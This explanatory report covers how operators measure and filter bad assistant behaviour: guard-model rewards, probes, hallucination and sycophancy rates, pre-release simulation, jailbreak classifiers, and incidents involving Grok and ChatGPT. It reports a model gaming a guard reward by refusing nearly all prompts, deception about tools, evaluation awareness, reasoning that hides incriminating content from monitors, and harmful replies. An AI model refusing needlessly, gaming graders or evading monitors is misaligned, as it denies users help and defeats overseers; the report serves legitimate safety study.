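A model trained with a guard model as the reward can raise its score by refusing, much as one trained on a fact-checker's scores can by saying less. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B with two different rewards. The first gave one point if Qwen3Guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and zero otherwise. The second gave an unsafe answer −10 or less, a refusal −5 or less, and any other answer a helpfulness score from a separate model. The table shows the results when the model answered without reasoning first.

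| Version | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard model's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and a penalty for refusing | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The first reward produced near-perfect safety scores. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so refusing most prompts would have been appropriate. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts.

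The second reward scored an unsafe answer below a refusal and a refusal below a safe, useful reply. The trained model rarely refused and was still much safer than before, though the two judges gave different estimates of how safe. The Qwen team used judges that had not supplied the reward, in case the model had learned to score well with Qwen3Guard without becoming safer. Qwen3-235B is a less independent judge than WildGuard because Qwen models also helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The new reward somewhat weakened other abilities. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

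*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to judge both safety and refusal for the training reward. On a sensitive prompt, the model earns 0.5 for a safe reply and another 1.0 for answering instead of refusing. If Qwen3Guard misjudges whether a reply is unsafe or a refusal, training will pass that mistake on to the model.

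### Rewarding a model with activation probes

Activation probes require little enough compute to score every answer during training, but detecting an error doesn't provide a way to fix it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), researchers shifted the hidden states of seven models along the direction that a probe associated with hallucination, but this corrected none of the wrong answers.

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own errors. While the model writes an answer, one probe identifies each factual claim and a second estimates whether it is hallucinated. If the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores form the main part of the reward. The reward is also multiplied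 by scores for writing clearly and staying on the subject.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

A model trained against a probe might learn to hide the signs that the probe detects. To prevent this, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore earn a higher reward only by changing its text, not its hidden states. The researchers found no sign of evasion, but they accept that longer training might produce it.

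The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and kept the best. The model made 63.6 claims per answer before training and, after training, 63.4 without corrections in the text and 59.1 with them, so the improvement did not come from making far fewer claims. The grading is less independent than in the KuaFu experiment because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data that trained the probes and counted the hallucinations at the end. A mistake it makes consistently would affect both, although the researchers checked many of its labels by hand.

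Most of the reduction in hallucinations depended on the probes still running. Putting corrections into the text made the model more careful in what it wrote next, which accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, and the corrected claims themselves accounted for another 13. The other 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place, and only that part would remain if an operator switched the probes off. The original model, with no extra training, hallucinated about 31% less when the probes were on and its corrections went into the text.

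## Measurements from assistants in public use

An operator can learn how often an assistant gives bad answers in ordinary use by sampling real conversations and having an automated grader label the answers. The grader acts as a monitor and does not filter what users see. Operators can test a new model on real prompts before its release or score the answers that users received.

### How often GPT-5 got facts wrong

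OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two GPT-5 models with their predecessors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. All four models could browse the web. A grading model, which also had web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
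|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The new models also made slightly fewer correct claims. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, the average answer contained about 1.1 wrong claims for o3 and about 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking, which also made half a correct claim fewer per answer. Answers from gpt-5-main, the faster model, lost more correct claims (0.9) than wrong ones (about 0.4). Some of its improvement may come from leaving out uncertain claims.

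People who checked the same claims as the grader agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, as SAFE had against crowd workers. But the grader marked no more than 13% of any model's claims as wrong. If the people checked a typical sample, claims that only the grader rejected could account for at most 13 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. In the other 12 points or more, people rejected claims that the grader had passed, and some of those could be errors it missed. The sample may also have contained far more flagged claims than ordinary answers do, but OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose the sample.

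The comparison between models is more reliable than the error rates. A grader that missed a third of every model's errors would lower all the measured rates by a third but leave their ratios unchanged. The comparison would be misleading if the newer model's errors were harder to find, which is plausible for a better model.

The gap between models was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, than on the ChatGPT prompts with browsing. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3.

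OpenAI compared one model with another, not the same model with and without a fact-checker, so these results don't measure the effect of a filter. OpenAI credits the improvement to training, which aimed to make the models browse more effectively and hallucinate less when they rely on memory.

### Later reports on accuracy

OpenAI repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, that version's hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current news. The five areas did not include medicine, where wrong answers can do serious harm.

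By August 2026 OpenAI was using harder prompts. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update to ChatGPT's models, reports results on three sets: requests that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two. OpenAI cautions that the underlying rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use.

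The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. The grader checked whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the biggest gains at the fastest settings. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI again warned that these error rates are far higher than those in ordinary traffic.

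Flagged conversations make a useful test because their errors mattered to somebody. However, users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set will contain few of the convincing mistakes that most need a fact-checker. The selection also favours new models. A model's answers vary between attempts, so even the model that made a flagged error would sometimes avoid it on a second try. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the flagged answers, part of Astra's lead over it comes from how OpenAI chose the test conversations.

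OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark appears to test for misleading claims about the model's own abilities, so the 4.2% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 4.5%.

OpenAI's published results therefore don't form a series. Hard prompts are better for measuring progress from one model to the next, because recent models make few mistakes on ordinary ones. But a company chooses which measurements to publish, and readers can't tell from the 2026 reports whether the share of ordinary ChatGPT answers with a major error is now above or below the 4.8% of August 2025.

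### Experiments on live traffic

In an A/B test, an operator gives a new model to some users while others keep the old one, then compares samples of the answers. OpenAI used this method to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, after that problem led it to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

While training GPT-5, OpenAI had answers scored for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. The detector's scores thus helped change the model, and the improvement carried over to real conversations without a filter. OpenAI did not say whether the live tests used a different grader from the one in training. The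 evidence would be stronger if they did, since a model can learn to score well on a particular grader.

OpenAI ran monitors that read GPT-5.2's private reasoning over large samples of A/B traffic. The monitors labelled 1.6% of the reasoning model's traffic deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This included invented facts and citations, false accounts of what a tool had returned, and answers that expressed more confidence than the reasoning behind them. Other researchers call much of this hallucination.

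The average in live use fell even though the model got worse in some situations. When OpenAI removed the image from questions about an image and demanded a strict answer format, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which left no way to report that the image was missing. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Such cases are presumably too rare in ChatGPT to affect the average much, but a user who forgets to attach an image may still get an invented answer.

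Tests and live traffic also gave different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version broke OpenAI's policies significantly more often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no such increase in live experiments and planned to investigate the difference. One explanation is that the simulated users were deliberately adversarial and real users mostly aren't. Another is that harmful replies about self-harm are so rare that the live experiments were too small to detect a change. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which is right.

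### Forecasting live behaviour before release

An A/B test exposes users to whatever is wrong with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which they tested at OpenAI. Their software takes a real conversation with the current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader labels the replies, and the share labeled bad is the forecast. After release, the same grader scores live traffic to check the forecast.

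The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, corporate customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore cover consumer chats, not the many products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

Williams and colleagues forecast rates for 20 kinds of bad behaviour by GPT-5.4 and made the same forecasts retrospectively for earlier models. Some kinds were disallowed content, such as certain sexual material, and others were misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about a tool. Neither category covers ordinary factual mistakes. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. The team finalised them before looking at the live results, but disclosed that they included a software change made after GPT-5.4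 came out.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. One involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

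Whether these forecasts are good depends on what else an operator could have used:

- **OpenAI's usual tests.** These consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.
- **Assuming that nothing changes.** The simulation was closer than the previous model's live rate for 11 of 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall. It did better where behaviour changed a lot, with 8 wins out of 11.

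The method is therefore most useful for detecting that a new model will behave differently, which is also what an operator most needs to know before a release. Across all the forecasts, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are many times more common than others, and a forecast that only got their order right would also correlate strongly.

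Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that worked differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. The team estimates that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product.

Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain some of this variation. A single published rate for an assistant can therefore depend heavily on which weeks the operator sampled.

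### What the graders can't count

The same graders, built on GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecast and the live rates, so a close match shows that the simulation resembles real use but not that either rate is correct. If the graders overlook some form of harm, it will be missing from both. The graders also belong to the same family as the models they grade, and models tend to share mistakes. False alarms distort the counts too, since wrongly flagging 0.01% of acceptable replies can double the total when only 10 replies in 100,000 are bad.

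OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would still happen 500 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests for rare, severe harms.

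Real conversations have the advantage that models rarely classify them as tests, in which they might behave better than usual. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the items in each traditional test set.

This advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a related comparison, 8.83% of Astra's simulated runs contained reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% of the original traffic. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where none of the three models showed such reasoning, and still found a reduction in serious flags of about 37%.

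The graders for misaligned actions also rely on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, mostly in tests where it was instructed to evade monitoring. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra also behaved better in tests that counted its actions.

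### What outsiders can measure with public chat logs

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Forecasts from WildChat identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

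An auditor could use such data to notice that one assistant produces some kind of harm ten times as often as another, but the data would be too imprecise to check a company's claim of a 30% improvement. Both the test and WildChat used only OpenAI's models, so the data may be less useful for monitoring other companies' assistants.

### Refusals and computing costs of filters in service

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on the drawbacks of running a filter in live use, for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks. According to *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. The second version adds about 1% to computing costs.

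The second version of Constitutional Classifiers saves computation by running an activation probe on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. United Nations University's explanatory article *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts the share sent on at about 5.5%. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to a single classifier that judges every exchange. The reduction relative to the first version is about 24-fold, from 23.7% added computation to 1%.

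*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. Together with the 5.5%, this implies that the second stage clears more than 99% of what the probe flags. The United Nations University article calls the 0.05% a false positive rate, but some of the refusals may have been justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

The improvement over the first version is harder to judge because the 0.38% is uncertain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version's effect on refusals among Claude's Free and Pro users was not statistically significant.

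Even so, 0.05% is far below the 23% of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts that WildGuard wrongly flagged in tests by Lek and colleagues, though few real messages are worded like that. Anthropic's classifiers also look for jailbreaks, not rudeness or factual mistakes. A toxicity filter or fact-checker with a broader target could easily block many more good answers.

OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools. It says this comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. In the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but it doesn't say how often.

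SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, sent harmful and harmless biology requests to Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Because these were test questions, the 4.7% doesn't measure how often Astra refuses real biology questions, but the increase suggests that the stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate users.

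Filters sometimes compensate for a weakness in the model. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than its predecessor, so OpenAI added safeguards around the model in ChatGPT to limit the effect. OpenAI says its tests suggest the safeguards help, but it gives no figures. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual material, and OpenAI again relied on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic sexual text from users.

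OpenAI runs its published tests of disallowed content without the filters that screen ChatGPT's answers, to make sure the model itself is good enough. The scores are therefore a fair measure of the model, but they don't show how much disallowed content reaches ChatGPT's users after filtering. The filters' logs don't show this either, because they record only the answers that were blocked.

To estimate how many bad answers a filter passes, an operator would have to have people review a random sample of the answers it passed. If one passed answer in 1,000 were bad, the reviewers would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Neither Anthropic's figures on refusals and cost nor OpenAI's reports on its models include such a count.

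## Reported failures and what the filters did

Reports of individual incidents sometimes show how a particular bad answer got past the checks, which published error rates don't. They can include what the assistant wrote, whether a detector flagged it and what people did next. They can't show how often such failures happen, since people mainly report the ones they notice and find shocking. They also can't show how many harms a filter prevented, because a blocked answer is usually recorded only in a company's log. Most of the evidence on the best-known incidents comes from companies defending themselves and from people suing them.

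### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X, so one bad reply can reach a large audience. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published on a US senator's website, states that Grok repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

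On the evening of 8 July, a statement on Grok's account said that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The wording suggests that xAI had no filter checking Grok's replies before they appeared, or had one that didn't work, though "ban" could also mean a new instruction to the model. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, asked xAI what steps it was taking and got no response. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which doesn't explain why nothing stopped its output.

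Grok's posts about its own behaviour are poor evidence, because a chatbot generates such explanations in the same way as any other text. About an hour before the xAI statement, one of them attributed the behaviour to "an earlier model iteration". The apology for "horrific behavior" that followed on 12 July is more useful because, according to Ha (2025) in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, it appeared to come from the company.

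An ordinary toxicity filter would probably have stopped many of the posts, since the commercial services in Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit caught most explicit abuse. Coded tropes are harder to detect, and a classifier that misses a phrase once is likely to keep missing it. A simple monitor that counted repeated phrases might have caught these. xAI also had some warning, since in May 2025 Grok had produced text doubting that the Nazis killed six million Jews.

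### An invented name, and the loss of harmless replies

Some of the same posts contained a factual error. Grok claimed to have identified a person as "Cindy Steinberg", who seems not to have existed. CBS News reported that users pointed out the mistake and that Grok appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok admitted the error several times but kept referring to Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation.

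It isn't clear whether xAI ran any automated check on such claims. A grounding checker might have passed this one if its source was a troll's post, and a checker that searched the web could have made the same mistake if it treated posts on X as evidence. The repetition should have been easier to prevent. Admitting the error in one reply doesn't stop the model from repeating it in the next, but once users had shown that the identification was wrong, software could have stored the rejected claim and compared later replies with it.

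xAI's emergency response also removed legitimate content. PinkNews, in *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), reported that the company restricted Grok to answering X users with images. This stopped the hateful text, but a user who wanted a news story explained couldn't get a written answer either. While the restriction lasted, it was in effect a text filter with a false positive rate of 100%. That may have been a sensible choice for a short time, given what Grok was posting.

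Wrongful blocks rarely attract as much attention as misses. Someone who gets a canned apology to a harmless question will usually rephrase it or give up, and has little reason to contact a journalist or a lawyer. Incident collections therefore contain far more misses than false alarms, although both are common in benchmark tests.

### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and offered to help write a note.

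The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image as the conversations went on. By their account, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's software never stopped a conversation.

If these counts are right, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have acted on only 23 messages. The weekly rise was a stronger signal than most of the individual scores, but software can detect it only by adding up a user's flags over time. The parents say OpenAI could do this analysis and chose not to use it to intervene.

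On his last night, Adam allegedly uploaded a photograph of a noose, and the system allegedly gave it a self-harm score of 0%. A classifier that scores only the image can't use the months of messages that came before it.

Adam's parents present these scores as OpenAI's own records, but where they list the scores, they don't explain how their lawyers obtained them. OpenAI offers its moderation service to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the saved chats through it after Adam's death. If they did, the scores would show what the detector could recognise rather than what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

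The count of 377 doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's replies, though the two call for different responses. A filter should block a reply that encourages suicide, but a message from someone in distress needs a good answer, and ending the conversation could leave that person worse off. Adam's parents argue for a firmer rule. They allege that OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, then instructed it to continue the conversation. They also cite ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books as evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the chats. This is weak evidence about filters, because the refusal may come from the model's training.

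### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a general post about ChatGPT. It describes classifiers that automatically block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. OpenAI conceded that some content had got through, usually because the classifier rated its severity too low, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. It also acknowledged that the model's safety training can weaken over a long conversation.

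The parents cite OpenAI's own tests on this last point. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when each was a conversation with several turns. The two sets of tests also used different items, so length may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI runs these tests without ChatGPT's filters, so they don't show what the moderation system would have caught.

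OpenAI answered the complaint in court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

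These arguments are mostly about who caused the death, and they don't settle whether the flags existed. The two sides' main factual claims could also both be true. An assistant can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write dangerous replies in between, so the number of recommendations is a poor measure of how safe the conversation was.

No court has established the parents' allegations. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raine case, despite objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the lawyers expect to join the joint proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It also describes separate suits by eight state attorneys general,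 who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of risk forward from earlier messages. OpenAI reports that, with these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect how the assistant treats someone for much longer than a false alarm on a single message, which affects only that message.

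### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them children at a school. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI classed the activity as "furtherance of violent activities", a label that describes the user's conduct and reveals little about ChatGPT's replies.

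In response to this flag, OpenAI staff discussed whether to tell the police, decided that the conversations didn't meet the company's standard of an "imminent and credible risk", and closed the account in June 2025, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed that it considered a referral and decided against one, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

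After OpenAI closed her account, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second one, which the company found only after the police had named her, eWEEK reported in *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police about the first account.

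The staff faced a base-rate problem, though the decision looks plainly wrong in hindsight. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, and very few of them go on to kill anyone. If, to invent a figure, 2,000 flagged accounts looked equally worrying and one belonged to a future killer, reporting them all would have sent the police 1,999 other people's private conversations. Judging OpenAI's standard fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts it reviewed and what their owners went on to do. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack in February.

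People outside the company may also be the best placed to raise an alarm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer, who also represents the Raines, said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs.

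Monitoring can also create legal risk for the operator. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An operator that had logged a flag on the relevant conversations would find it harder to argue that it could not have known. This could discourage companies from recording more than they are prepared to act on.

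### Where the failures arose

| Failure | Where it arose | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | No filter, or one that missed; deletion came after people had read the posts | Which of the two it was |
| Grok's "Cindy Steinberg" claims | No effective fact-check, and users' corrections didn't last | Whether any software checked the claims |
| Adam Raine's conversations | Flags that stopped nothing (alleged) | Whether OpenAI had the scores at the time |
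| Adam Raine's last photograph | A detector that missed (alleged) | The same |
| First Tumbler Ridge account | A flag that led to a ban but no report to the police | Whether a report would have prevented the attack |
| Second Tumbler Ridge account | Monitoring that missed a banned user's return | What she used the account for |

Each kind of failure needs a different fix. xAI could have prevented much of the harm by checking Grok's replies before posting them, since deleting a post doesn't help people who have already read it. A lower threshold or a better classifier might have caught the photograph. But neither would have helped with the first Tumbler Ridge account or, if Adam Raine's parents are right, with his messages. The detector had already flagged both, and a benchmark would have counted those flags as successes.

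## Whether filtering an assistant counts as aligning it

An operator that learns its assistant sometimes encourages people to skip meals can retrain the model until it stops, or add a filter that blocks those answers. If both methods work equally well, users get the same protection. Researchers and companies disagree about whether the filter makes the assistant better aligned, partly because they define "aligned" differently.

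### Two meanings of "alignment"

Some researchers use "alignment" for anything that brings an assistant's answers closer to what its developers want. *SEALGuard* (2025), which covers filters for Southeast Asian languages, calls guardrails "external safety alignment mechanisms". *RSafe* (2025) counts toxicity classifiers and blocking as the last of three stages of safety alignment, after cleaning the training data and training on human preferences.

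Others use "alignment" only for the model itself. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts alignment, which trains a model to have safety as a goal, with control, which imposes safety from outside. Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Its first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Its second, which includes monitoring, limits harm "even if the model is misaligned".

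OpenAI has used both meanings of alignment. Its 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed new guardrails among the steps to "realign the model's behavior". In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed model alignment separately from blocking safeguards and monitoring.

A filter that keeps bad answers from users, while the model still writes them, improves alignment in the first sense but not the second. The two camps can agree on every fact about such a filter and still disagree about whether it makes the assistant more aligned.

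For harm to count as misalignment, Shah and colleagues also require that the AI know, in a broad sense of "know", that it is acting against its developer's intent. A model that repeats a wrong date it has learned is making a mistake, but one that gives a date it knows to be wrong is misaligned. A fact-checker flags both answers, so its error count doesn't measure alignment in this sense.

### The whole product

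One position is that only how the finished product behaves matters, so a working filter is a real gain. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a well-known argument for looking beyond the model. They point out that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so the only way to stop it writing phishing emails is to stop it writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

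This argument supports output filters less than it seems to, because a filter that checks the same email has no more information about the link than the model had. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. They also favour reviewing accounts afterwards, when an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together. Their claim is mostly about misuse. They think it applies less to toxicity, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely on it for legal or medical advice. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules don't help in choosing between them.

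A better argument for filters is that training can't fully guarantee safe behavior. Ramnauth and colleagues note that alignment data covers only a sparse sample of possible conversations, so training on it gives only statistical guarantees. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that if a well-aligned model fails in a situation nobody foresaw, a robot without outside safeguards has nothing to stop the action.

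OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace software allow a rough comparison between changing a model and changing what surrounds it. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and many chances for unwanted outcomes, such as data leaks. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | All unwanted outcomes, without policy | All unwanted outcomes, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
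|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions about as often as Astra did without it, so someone who cared only about payments would have had little reason to prefer the newer model. Across all unwanted outcomes, though, Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. Like a filter, the policy leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it isn't a filter because it works by changing what the model does.

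### What the model tends to do

A second position is that alignment concerns the model's own tendencies, which a filter doesn't change. In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls model alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". It writes of the model's underlying alignment, "There is no substitute for this." That statement is about misbehaviour that starts with the model rather than with users. OpenAI says that classifiers around the model make it much harder to get harmful help through jailbreaks.

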